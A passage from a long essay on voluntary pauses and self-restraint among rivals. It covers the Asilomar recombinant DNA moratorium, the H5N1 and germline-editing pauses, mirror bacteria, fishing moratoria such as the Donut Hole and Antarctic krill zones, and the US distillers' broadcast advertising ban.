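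Even scientists who saw no danger had a political reason to comply. Many researchers expected the government to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves, and a scandal would have made regulation more likely for the whole field, including whoever caused it. We can't tell from one case which of these reasons mattered most. The moratorium also lasted only seven months, so it is weak evidence of how long researchers would have waited if the conference had failed.

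### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

The conference met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975. The 153 participants were 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Some scientists did not want to call any experiment hazardous because they worried the pause might become a permanent ban. Others feared that governments would ban the research unless scientists showed they took the hazards seriously.

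Berg recalled that the debate changed when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. Participants then no longer had to choose between stopping all the experiments and allowing them all. The British biologist Sydney Brenner proposed breeding bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last evening, law professor Roger Dworkin explained how scientists might be legally liable if their experiments hurt someone. Grace reports that the talk frightened the participants and encouraged them to agree on something the next day.

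The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most of the work go ahead with safeguards. It set out four levels of containment. The lowest required laboratory coats and banned eating, drinking and smoking at work. The highest required airlocks, showers on leaving, and equipment to filter or burn the air from safety cabinets. Some experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory and stayed on hold, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

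The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they did not expect a consensus, but Brenner forced a vote, and the participants overwhelmingly supported the recommendations. Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against. Watson and Cohen had signed the letter the previous July, so the signers had split within seven months.

Historians disagree about when the pause ended. Grace dates its end to the conference. On the day the conference closed, an NIH committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. But many experiments required weakened bacteria that nobody had yet bred, or laboratories that few people could afford. Peterson says experiments resumed when the NIH guidelines were adopted in mid-1976. Some researchers therefore waited nearly two years. By then an NIH official was warning that "the scientists are close to mutiny waiting for the Guidelines."

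The drafting was slow partly because the NIH committee's first full version, in 1975, looked weaker than what the conference had agreed. Berg and other participants protested, 48 biologists signed a joint letter against it, and the committee tightened the rules in December. NIH issued the final guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level (P1 to P4) and a biological containment level (EK1 to EK3). At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

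NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone. It could withhold money from the scientists it funded, and companies followed its guidelines voluntarily. The government later gave companies a stronger reason to comply by announcing that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. Over a few years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none passed. As experiments continued without accidents, NIH relaxed the rules.

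The known breaches all came after the pause, under the guidelines. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan accepts that Ullrich misunderstood the rule at first. But Ullrich learned on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified, and did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March, after confirming that the experiment had worked. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid. NIH officials knew of the breach by March, but the public learned of it only when *Science* reported it at the end of September. Investigators recommended no further action, although a federal judge in a later patent case doubted that they had found all the facts.

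NIH suspended the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas of Harvard for five months over a missing document, before investigators decided that he had broken no safety rule. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the guidelines by putting recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. These penalties were uneven, but a biologist who depended on public money had reason to fear them.

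### The programme that the pause did not reach

A scientist who worked in secret for a government and did not want to publish had no reason to fear them. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. Four months later it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soviet scientists were to use the new molecular genetics to make germs hardier, more virulent and better able to overcome antibiotics and vaccines. Berg and his colleagues later asked everyone to put off certain experiments, including those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

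It is not known whether Soviet laboratories did any of the deferred experiments during the seven-month pause. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that all official documents from the period are still classified. But the Soviet government had committed itself to such research before the pause began and continued it long afterwards.

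Part of the motive was to get money for science. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed a crank, Trofim Lysenko, and banned the teaching of ordinary genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw weapons as the quickest way to pay for catching up. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that nobody in the Party would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you’ll get full support."

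Soviet officials also told their weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 and foreign journalists had watched the destruction of its stocks. The Soviet health minister toured the former weapons laboratories in 1972 but complained that the visit was superficial. American intelligence made the mistrust worse by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret programme continued. Leitenberg calls this deception incomprehensibly foolish but doubts that it influenced the Soviet decision.

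The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and the Soviet government guarded it more closely than its nuclear weapons. Outsiders know about it mainly from scientists and administrators who worked in its civilian branch, some of whom defected. The first defector, a laboratory director, went to Britain only in October 1989, almost eighteen years after the expansion began. Even then the Soviet Union faced little beyond diplomatic pressure. American and British leaders and officials asked it to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but its three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote. Despite the programme's size, the weapons in the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still contained ordinary strains that had not been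 genetically modified.

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left weapons off the agenda. *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026) quotes Berg as saying, "We didn't discuss biological warfare." Baltimore explained that he and his colleagues had believed, "somewhat naively", that every country was keeping to the treaty.

### Who decided what to discuss

The organisers excluded both weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. They concentrated on how to do the experiments safely, with little discussion of whether to do them at all. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, complained that they considered mainly the experiments scientists wanted to carry out and ignored commercial uses and possible misuse.

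Critics also objected to the guest list. Most of the people deciding whether the research should continue had a professional interest in continuing it, and few experts in public health or the environment attended. The organisers did invite Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People. When he could not come and suggested a younger member in his place, they refused, saying they wanted senior scientists.

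Some participants also disliked the changes the organisers made to the recommendations after the vote. One member of a working group argued that no recombinant DNA work should go ahead until scientists knew more about the risks, but the final statement does not include his report. Cohen and Boyer later described an atmosphere so unpleasant that people were afraid to speak or vote as they believed, although some did vote against the recommendations.

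Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They thought a similar meeting on stem cells would fail because people disagree about those on moral grounds. Berg added that the presence of journalists kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting that imposed its conclusions on everyone else. This explains well how 150 people reached agreement in a few days, but it doesn't answer Krimsky, who doubted that those people should have settled the matter among themselves. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, evidently saw this problem and insisted on public hearings before issuing the guidelines, against the wishes of some scientists. NIH later enlarged its advisory committee so that a third of the members came from outside science.

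A wider agenda would probably have made little difference to weapons programmes, though, because a government secretly preparing to break a treaty was unlikely to stop at the request of a conference of biologists.

### Bird flu: sixty days that became a year

In 2011 two laboratories made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, the animals most often used as stand-ins for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led the work in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan. H5N1 rarely passed from person to person, but more than 60 per cent of infected people died, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. The teams wanted to know which mutations public health officials should look for in wild viruses. Others feared that their papers would show terrorists how to make a pandemic.

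Both teams had US government funding, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes, and both had submitted their work to leading journals. The editors asked a US government advisory board to review the papers. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after they had been submitted for publication. In December 2011 the board asked the journals to leave out the details of the methods.

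The following month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop such research for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that the signers would do nothing likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, nor experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Unlike Berg's group, which had acted before anyone was known to have done the most worrying experiments, the flu researchers stopped after they had the results and in the middle of a public row.

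The researchers had said they wanted time for a wider discussion, but they did not control how long it would take, and sixty days proved far too short. Governments had to decide how secure the laboratories should be and whether to keep funding the work. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended keeping the pause while those discussions continued. The signers extended it for almost eight months. Three leading flu researchers then argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close. A year after the first announcement, 40 researchers declared the moratorium over, but asked colleagues in countries that had not yet decided on their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting.

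The pause gained time but did not settle the dispute. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full that year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that might make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, and did not lift that ban until December 2017. Hank Greely observed in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* that the government, not the researchers, decided on this second halt.

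Any laboratory with the virus, suitable animals and enough expertise could have broken the voluntary pause, including laboratories whose leaders had never signed. Funders might have noticed a breach, and journal editors certainly would have when the results reached them, since they had first raised the question. No breach by a signer has come to light. The signers had set no penalty, but anyone who broke the pause while relying on American money would have taken a considerable risk.

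### Edited embryos

A pause on heritable genome editing is much harder for researchers to keep, because some may regard a breach as a medical breakthrough. This editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that any resulting children can pass on. Some countries had made it illegal before anyone could do it reliably. Cook-Deegan noted in the 1990s that Germany treated it as a crime and Britain would not license it, while the American advisory committee said only that it would not consider proposals "at present". He preferred the American wording because officials could change it without passing a law if a safe and useful treatment appeared.

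By 2015 a new tool, CRISPR, had made gene editing much easier and cheaper. That March a group of scientists, including Berg and Baltimore, called in *Science* for researchers to hold off editing the human germline in patients while a wider discussion took place. Greely thought this might become another Asilomar. In December Baltimore chaired an international summit in Washington. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. They thought laboratory research should continue.

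This pause was much looser than the one of 1974. The organisers did not say who would judge whether society agreed, or when, and they could not punish anyone who went ahead. Far more people could also break it, since a fertility clinic could obtain the necessary tools and needed only one willing couple.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5*, which HIV uses to enter cells, to make the girls resistant to infection. Other scientists condemned the experiment as dangerous and medically unnecessary. He had always meant to make the births public, and a journalist found the registration of his trial just before the announcement, but by then the girls had been born and the edits could not be undone. Several American scientists had known of his plans or of the pregnancy and had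 not alerted the public. Their silence shows a serious weakness in a pause that depends on colleagues to notice and object.

He lost his university post, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a large fine for practising medicine illegally. The court also confirmed that a third edited child had been born. Scientists could condemn He, but the state punished him. China has since made it an explicit crime to implant an edited human embryo.

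In March 2019, between the announcement and the trial, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. Berg was one of them. They wanted governments to promise not to allow any heritable editing in patients for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, joined an international discussion, and satisfied itself that the use was justified and had broad support at home. The plan relied on national regulators, who could forbid the work, whereas the 2015 statement had relied mainly on scientists to restrain themselves.

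Governments did not adopt the proposed moratorium on heritable genome editing as an international agreement. Some leading scientists preferred setting strict conditions for a first acceptable use to calling for a "moratorium", a word they thought too rigid. At a third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers still called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being. Most scientists seem to have respected that view. But Asilomar had needed every laboratory to wait only a few months, while the restraint on genome editing has no agreed end, and He Jiankui broke it within three years.

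### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria might largely fail to recognise it or break it down. If it could also find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

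The scientists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not object to work on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make longer-lasting drugs. Some of the scientists had hoped to build mirror cells, and one of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, dropped her work towards that goal.

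The scientists gave up less than it might seem. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need heavy investment, and most of the expected medical benefits came from mirror molecules rather than from whole bacteria. Once they accepted the danger, they had as much to fear from success as anyone else. Their situation looks closer to Harmony than to a prisoner's dilemma, though it may not stay that way if the work becomes cheap or somebody decides the danger is exaggerated.

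The scientists disagree more about how early to stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could help produce useful drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers debated where work should stop. Whether a laboratory working on a mirror ribosome is keeping the pause could therefore depend on how the pause is defined.

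Anyone trying to build a mirror bacterium would currently need years of funding and unusual chemicals, so funders and suppliers would have a good chance of noticing before the work was finished. A scientist who went ahead could lose funding and reputation, but the warning created no legal penalty, and a government could fund the work in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. If the 2024 estimate is right, nobody can build a mirror bacterium in 2026, so it is not yet known whether scientists would hold back once they could.

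## When do rival fishing fleets agree to stop fishing?

A trawler crew that holds back gives up fish it could sell today, unlike scientists who hold off making mirror bacteria. The fish may grow and breed in the meantime, but a rival may catch them.

Suppose that six fleets share a stock. Each can catch one tonne now or leave it in the water to grow by half by next year, when the fleets will split whatever is there equally. If all six wait, each gets 1.5 tonnes. If all six fish, each gets 1 tonne and the stock is gone. A fleet that fishes while the other five wait gets 1 tonne now and 1.25 next year, for a total of 2.25. A fleet that waits while the other five fish gets only 0.25, because it shares its 1.5 tonnes six ways. In this invented example, the fleets face a prisoner's dilemma.

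Waiting is also profitable only if the fish recover fast enough to be worth more than the money a fleet could have earned from them in the meantime. Retaliation is a weaker threat than it was in the trenches. A fleet can respond to a breach by fishing again, but there is little left to catch if the rival has already taken most of the stock.

Some fishers manage to restrain each other. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared pastures, irrigation systems, fisheries and other shared resources, including some that their users had managed successfully for centuries. In the lasting cases, everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource. The users helped to make the rules, they, or people who answered to them, watched for breaches, and penalties started small and grew with each offence.

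The anthropologist James Acheson described a rougher version in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988). Fishers from each harbour treated a stretch of sea as their own, although they had no legal right to it. An outsider who set traps there might first find a knot tied round his buoy or a trap door left open. This warning took almost no effort to give, and everyone knew that if he kept coming, somebody would cut his traps loose.

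Lobster gangs depend on keeping outsiders away. Fleets cannot do this on the high seas, beyond any country's 200-mile zone, because generally only the state whose flag a ship flies can enforce fishing rules against it.

### Pollock in the Donut Hole

American and Russian waters surround the Donut Hole, a patch of high seas in the central Bering Sea that covers about 55,000 square nautical miles. Dunlap (1994) explains in *A Pollock-Fishing Agreement for the Central Bering Sea* that both countries reserved more of the fishing in their own zones for themselves in the late 1980s. Foreign trawlers moved into the Donut Hole, where nobody limited the catch of pollock passing between the two zones.

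The pollock catch in the central Bering Sea rose from 181,200 tonnes in 1984 to 1,447,600 in 1989, according to the Central Bering Sea pollock convention's *Report of the 28th Annual Conference of the Parties* (2024). It then fell to 293,400 tonnes in 1991 and 10,000 in 1992. In August 1992, after eighteen months of talks, China, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Russia and the United States agreed to suspend pollock fishing there in 1993 and 1994. By then, the catch they were giving up was less than one per cent of the 1989 peak.

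Dunlap writes that the moratorium also covered American and Russian waters, but vessels caught more than 1.3 million tonnes of pollock in the eastern Bering Sea in 1993. The United States stopped fishing for pollock around Bogoslof Island, where an important part of the Donut Hole stock is thought to spawn, but both coastal states still had large pollock fisheries at home. The other four states gave up the only Bering Sea pollock they could catch without another state's permission.

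The six states then negotiated a convention, which came into force on 8 December 1995, according to NOAA Fisheries' *The Convention on the Conservation and Management of the Pollock Resources*. Under its 1992 terms, the moratorium was due to expire almost a year earlier, yet vessels caught only traces of pollock in the hole in 1995.

Under the convention, nobody may fish commercially for pollock in the hole while the stock is below 1.67 million tonnes. If the parties cannot agree on the size of the stock, an American and a Russian institution try to agree on a figure. If those institutions lack the data, the American estimate for the Bogoslof area counts as 60 per cent of the total. A government therefore cannot reopen the hole by disputing the science. Dunlap reports that the other parties trusted the American figures because the United States produced them in public and applied them to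 its own fishermen.

Commercial fishing had not resumed by July 2024, more than thirty years after the moratorium began. The 2020 survey around Bogoslof implied a total stock of about 575,000 tonnes, roughly a third of the threshold. The fleets had caught two and a half times that 2020 estimate in 1989 alone. Overfishing may not be the only cause. According to NOAA Fisheries' summary of one of the parties' meetings, a Russian scientist suggested that changes in climate had affected how well the pollock reproduced.

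Japan had signed in the hope of fishing again, and in 2023 it told the other parties that the long closure was unfortunate. It also objected that the United States had suspended the Bogoslof survey that year for lack of money. The Americans replied that a large change in the stock was unlikely and that they expected to survey again in 2024. But the parties cannot show that the stock has recovered without a survey, so a budget cut in one country could keep the fishery closed.

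### An ocean nobody had fished

Diplomats could cite the Donut Hole as an example when the Arctic ice began to retreat, although the central Arctic Ocean had no commercial fishery to close. In July 2015, the United States, Russia, Canada, Norway and Denmark, acting with Greenland, promised to keep their fishing vessels out of 1.1 million square miles of it (Anchorage Daily News, 2015).

The promise did not cover the countries with the largest long-distance fleets, so in October 2018 the five signed a binding agreement with China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the European Union. It came into force in June 2021 for an initial sixteen years and renews for five years at a time unless a party objects. The signatories also agreed to study the ocean together to learn whether it held enough fish to be worth catching.

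By a strict definition, this was hardly a pause, because nobody yet had anything to gain by fishing. Agreement was also easier because there was no existing fishery. No government had to keep crews in port or pay companies for idle ships, and no country could claim a share of the catch based on a history of fishing there. No valuable fish stock has yet moved north and tested the agreement.

### Seabed that few people wanted to trawl

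In July 2006, four fishing companies closed eleven areas of the southern Indian Ocean to their own trawlers. The areas covered 309,000 square kilometres of seabed, about the size of Norway. The companies, from Australia, Mauritius, New Zealand and Namibia, were the ones then active in the region's high-seas deep-water fishery, according to IW:LEARN's *Southern Indian Ocean Deep-sea Fishers Association (SIODFA)*. They announced the closures through the association in *Fishing Companies Announce World’s First Voluntary Closures to High-Seas Deepwater Trawling* (SIODFA, 2006).

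The companies had reason to fear a ban on all bottom trawling on the high seas. In SIODFA's *Benthic Protected Areas in the Southern Indian Ocean* (2016), they acknowledge that several governments were ready to support one if the United Nations General Assembly took up the idea that autumn. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of some sixty groups, called the closures "woefully inadequate" and suggested that their purpose was to head off a temporary ban. Mike Hagler of Greenpeace, quoted by ENN, thought the areas might be too deep to trawl or already fished out.

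The companies' own figures largely support Hagler. About 94 per cent of the closed seabed is more than 1,500 metres deep, close to the greatest depth at which they trawl. Farthing, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Consideration of High Seas Benthic Protected Areas within SIOFA Jurisdiction*, list "little or no fishing interest" among the reasons for choosing most of the areas. One exception was Bridle, a group of ridges where 36 boats had fished in the 2000 season, but SIODFA thought only 10 to 25 per cent of the original fish were left there.

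Still, the companies gave up some potential catch. The closures covered about 11 per cent of the seabed between 700 and 1,000 metres deep in the region's main fishing areas, and 16 per cent between 1,000 and 1,500 metres. They also included Atlantis Bank, a flat-topped underwater mountain where trawlers had reportedly caught 1,000 tonnes of alfonsino, a valuable deep-water fish. The companies later closed part of another underwater mountain, Middle of What, next to grounds they still fished.

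The closures have also lasted. In 2018 the governments that manage the region's fisheries under the Southern Indian Ocean Fisheries Agreement (SIOFA) closed five of the areas to bottom trawling, though IUCN's *Progress in the Southern Indian Ocean towards better protection of biodiversity* (2018) called this the least that observers had expected. By 2024 Australia, the Cook Islands and Thailand had made staying out of all the areas a condition of their fishing licences. SIOFA's *Conservation and Management Measure for Benthic Fishery Closures* (2025) made twelve closures binding and noted that the companies had kept out of them since 2006. Nine are closed to all bottom fishing, and some longline vessels may still fish in the other three. The measure does not cover the Agulhas Plateau, almost a quarter of the area that the companies had closed, because it lies outside SIOFA's waters.

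The areas turned out to be worth protecting, even if few companies wanted to fish them. The Delegation of Australia's *Expert review of SIODFA proposed Benthic Protected Areas* (2019) presents a 2017 review that found most of them met at least some of SIOFA's criteria. *The development of a spatial management Protocol* (Timmiss, Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) describes how governments used such criteria to turn voluntary closures into official ones. By 2024, the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, which had dismissed the closures in 2006, was urging governments to adopt proposed protected areas (*Progressing marine protection in SIOFA*, 2024).

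The companies' restraint is therefore poor evidence that rivals will give up something valuable. It did protect the seabed from newcomers, who might not have known what was down there, but only after governments made the closures binding on them, which took nineteen years.

### Krill after the official limit lapsed

Krill are small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat, and companies sell them as oil and animal feed. They are not scarce. According to The Fish Site (2026), the annual catch limit for the main fishing area, in the south-west Atlantic, is 620,000 tonnes, less than one per cent of the krill that a 2019 survey found there. Conservationists worry mainly that ships crowd into the places where penguins feed.

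In 2018 five krill companies from Norway, Chile, South Korea and China agreed to keep away from penguin colonies on the Antarctic Peninsula during the breeding season. The agreement covers three zones totalling 74,400 square kilometres, according to *Management of the krill fishery*, published by the companies' association, ARK. ARK now has eight members, which account for more than 90 per cent of the krill catch.

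An official rule also spread the catch out. From 2009 the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) allowed fleets to take no more than 155,000 of the 620,000 tonnes from the waters around the Peninsula. CCAMLR works by consensus, and in 2024 its member governments failed to agree on extending the rule. It expired on 30 November, after which the fleets could take all 620,000 tonnes wherever they liked.

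| Season (December to November) | Antarctic Peninsula | South Orkney Islands | South Georgia | Total, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 153,587 | 184,836 | 85,780 | 424,203 |
| 2023–24 | 164,641 | 176,789 | 156,920 | 498,350 |
| 2024–25 | 359,266 | 260,630 | 5,022 | 624,918 |

For ten years the Peninsula catch had stayed between about 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes. In the first season without the rule it more than doubled, and Norwegian and Chinese vessels took 92 per cent of it. The companies could have kept to the old limit voluntarily, but the fishery closes for everyone when the combined catch reaches 620,000 tonnes, so one company could take whatever another left.

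The fishery closed on 1 August 2025, four months early, for the first time in its history. The fleets had gone almost 5,000 tonnes over the limit because they report their catches only every five days and caught more than expected in the last few days, according to Oceanographic. *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that they reached the limit again on 12 August 2026. The governments met again that October but agreed on neither new krill rules nor a marine reserve around the Peninsula, according to *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026).

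The voluntary zones seem to have lasted longer than the official rule. According to an industry statement in Aqua Culture Asia Pacific's *Antarctic krill fishery set to close this week* (2026), they have been closed from 1 October to 15 March every year since 2019. Vessels also reportedly took nearly 90 per cent of the 2026 Peninsula catch after 1 April. That figure is weak evidence that every ship stayed out of the zones, since it would be much the same if a few had fished there in January.

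According to CCAMLR's monthly figures, vessels took 44,263 tonnes of krill from Peninsula waters in December 2024 and January 2025, in the middle of the breeding season, after taking none there in the same months a year earlier. They did not necessarily break the voluntary pause, because its zones cover only part of those waters. But this means a company can observe the pause and still catch far more krill just outside the zones.

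The companies may also lose little by staying out of the zones. Even in 2023–24, with the official rule in force, vessels took 83 per cent of their Peninsula catch after 1 April, when the zones were open. Either the companies fished later in the year because of the zones, or they preferred to fish then anyway.

### Watching ships

A fishing vessel is much easier to watch than a laboratory. It is large and often spends days on the fishing ground, and a transmitter can report its position by satellite. Under the Donut Hole convention, vessels must carry these transmitters throughout the Bering Sea and give 48 hours' notice before entering the hole. The treaty text, which the Marine Mammal Commission reprints, requires governments to share the positions in real time. A vessel fishing for pollock in the hole must also accept an observer from another party if that party asks. Officials of any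 party may board and inspect the vessel, but only its own government can prosecute. In 2023 the US Coast Guard reported no known incursions.

A ship's position doesn't show what its net is doing. The Indian Ocean companies anticipated this problem. They mainly wanted to protect the seabed, but they also banned towing nets through the water above it, because otherwise they would have had trouble proving that a ship inside a closed area had not touched the bottom. Where some fishing is still legal, someone has to be on board to observe it. When SIOFA closed its first five areas only to trawling, it required longline and trap vessels working there to carry observers at all times.

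ARK relies more on records than on patrols. According to ARK, an expert panel analyses members' fishing data, and a wider group then reviews how well the zones are working. An annual review would reveal a breach later than a transmitter would, but the breach would still be on record when the panel met, and a krill company expects to fish for many more seasons.

Tracking is less useful against a ship whose government has not joined any agreement. If such a ship started fishing in the Donut Hole, the treaty's parties could complain to its government and take whatever steps international law allowed, but they could not arrest the crew. The shortage of pollock has probably done more than the treaty to keep outsiders away.

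Like the successful groups Ostrom and Acheson studied, the krill and trawling companies were few in number, knew each other's ships, and had drawn clear boundaries. But they had no equivalent of cutting an intruder's traps. A krill company that caught a rival in a closed zone could retaliate by fishing there too, but that would harm the penguins more than the rival.

### Before, during and after a profitable fishery

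Fleets agreed not to fish at all in the two places where they had the least to give up. In the Arctic they had not started fishing, and in the Donut Hole they had almost run out of fish. Acting early is better, because the Arctic states still have whatever fish are there, while the Donut Hole stock has not recovered in more than thirty years. But before a fishery exists, governments may not know what they are protecting, and they can't be sure they will still want to protect it once it is worth money.

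Among these cases, krill comes closest to a pause in a fishery that is still profitable. The companies stopped fishing in certain places for part of the year, but they did not limit how much they caught. When the official limit on the Peninsula lapsed, they did not replace it with one of their own. ARK's members took almost the whole catch, so they could have tried, but they would have had to agree on how much each could take, which is much harder than agreeing to avoid areas near penguins.

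## What happens when competing companies all hold back?

If the krill companies had tried to divide the Peninsula catch among themselves, they might have run into legal trouble. In many countries, competition law forbids rivals to agree on how much each will produce, even when they mean well. A company that decides by itself to produce less usually breaks no law. Companies that want to hold back can therefore agree to do it together and risk prosecution, or decide separately and hope that enough others do the same.

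American distillers agreed with one another to hold back, as did the traders who buy soy from the Brazilian Amazon. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft acted separately when they stopped or limited sales of face recognition to US police in 2020.

### Sixty years without whisky on the radio

American distillers gave up radio advertising in 1936, three years after the end of Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol. Nobody seems to have written down why. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, a spokeswoman for their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), said the distillers had only just got their licences back and offered the advertising ban as an olive branch. In 1948 they extended it to television, which they regarded as "radio with pictures". Brewers and winemakers made no such promise and went on advertising.

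The ban held well. In late 1958 the trade newsletter Television Digest asked regulators, broadcasters and temperance groups about breaches, and they knew of hardly any beyond those by a few stations already in the news. One Florida radio station had been offering to take spirits advertisements since January, but its staff said no advertisers had responded.

A distiller could not cheat in secret, because an advertisement is useless unless people see or hear it. It also needed a station willing to sell it airtime. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) had its own code, which banned spirits advertising, and 60 per cent of television stations subscribed to it in 1958. Only 19 per cent of radio stations did, but according to the NAB nearly all radio stations followed the rule anyway. Broadcast Law Blog (2007) explains that many stations promised to follow the code when they applied to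 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for a licence, because this was a quick way to show they would serve the public.

Both industries were also afraid of Congress. The House and Senate held six sets of hearings on alcohol advertising between 1948 and 1954 but passed no ban, according to the Congressional Research Service (1985). *Spirits on the Air?* (Paisner, 1961) reports that in August 1961, after reports that more stations were taking liquor advertisements, two senators warned the NAB that Congress would legislate if self-regulation failed. Broadcasters feared that such a law would also cover beer and wine, according to Broadcasting Telecasting's *Hard liquor advertising on radio-tv* (1961). At a broadcasters' conference in 1958, 65 per cent of those surveyed approved of a station's plan to accept liquor advertising, but only 9 per cent said they were accepting any themselves.

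The ban may have cost the distillers little as long as they were competing mainly with each other. Thomas Hemphill, writing for the Cato Institute (1998), reports that the Federal Trade Commission reviewed the research and found no reliable evidence that advertising significantly changes how much people drink. If advertisements mostly move drinkers from one brand to another, distillers who all stay off television save money and lose no customers to one another. They were still in a prisoner's dilemma, because any one of them could have gained by being the only one to advertise, but everybody would have noticed a breach the same evening.

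The ban survived even though a few companies advertised anyway. In 1961 Publicker, a Philadelphia distiller outside the trade association, bought spots on about thirty mostly small stations. WQXR, the New York Times radio station, defied the NAB code and sold late-evening slots to two whisky advertisers, according to Time. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reports that an importer had also advertised brandy on Spanish-language television over the years without much fuss.

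### Why Seagram's defection was different

Seagram was one of the world's biggest distillers and a member of DISCUS. In March 1996 it showed a whisky commercial on cable during an equestrian event, and in June it moved to a broadcast station in Corpus Christi, Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1996). In a 27-page memorandum written in the autumn of 1995, Seagram executives had decided to gradually start advertising on cable and local stations without announcing that they were leaving the ban.

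The distillers were worried about losing sales to beer. Americans bought about 200 million cases of spirits in 1979 and 135 million in 1996. Between 1970 and 1995, spirits fell from 44 to 29 per cent of the alcohol market, while beer rose from 45 to 59 per cent. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995. The ban cannot have caused the decline in spirits by itself, because it had been in force for decades before sales peaked, and drinkers had also become more concerned about their health and drink-driving laws. But it kept distillers off the media that best reached people under thirty, the group they most wanted to win back.

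Distillers also had less reason to fear Congress. In May 1996 the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island law against advertising liquor prices, which made it much harder for legislators to ban truthful advertisements. That June a congressman introduced a bill to turn the distillers' voluntary ban into law, but it stalled. Some observers thought Seagram would gain even from a crackdown, as long as the crackdown also took beer ads off the air.

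The other distillers could have retaliated only by advertising too, which many of them already wanted to do. Two companies soon followed Seagram. United Distillers, which sold Dewar's and Johnnie Walker, said it had no plans to advertise but fully supported Seagram's right to do so. On 7 November 1996 the DISCUS policy board, whose eight members represented about 90 per cent of the spirits sold in the country, voted unanimously to drop the ban. The members had not followed Publicker in 1961 because they still thought the ban was protecting them. By 1996 they seem to have been waiting for someone else to take the political risk of going first.

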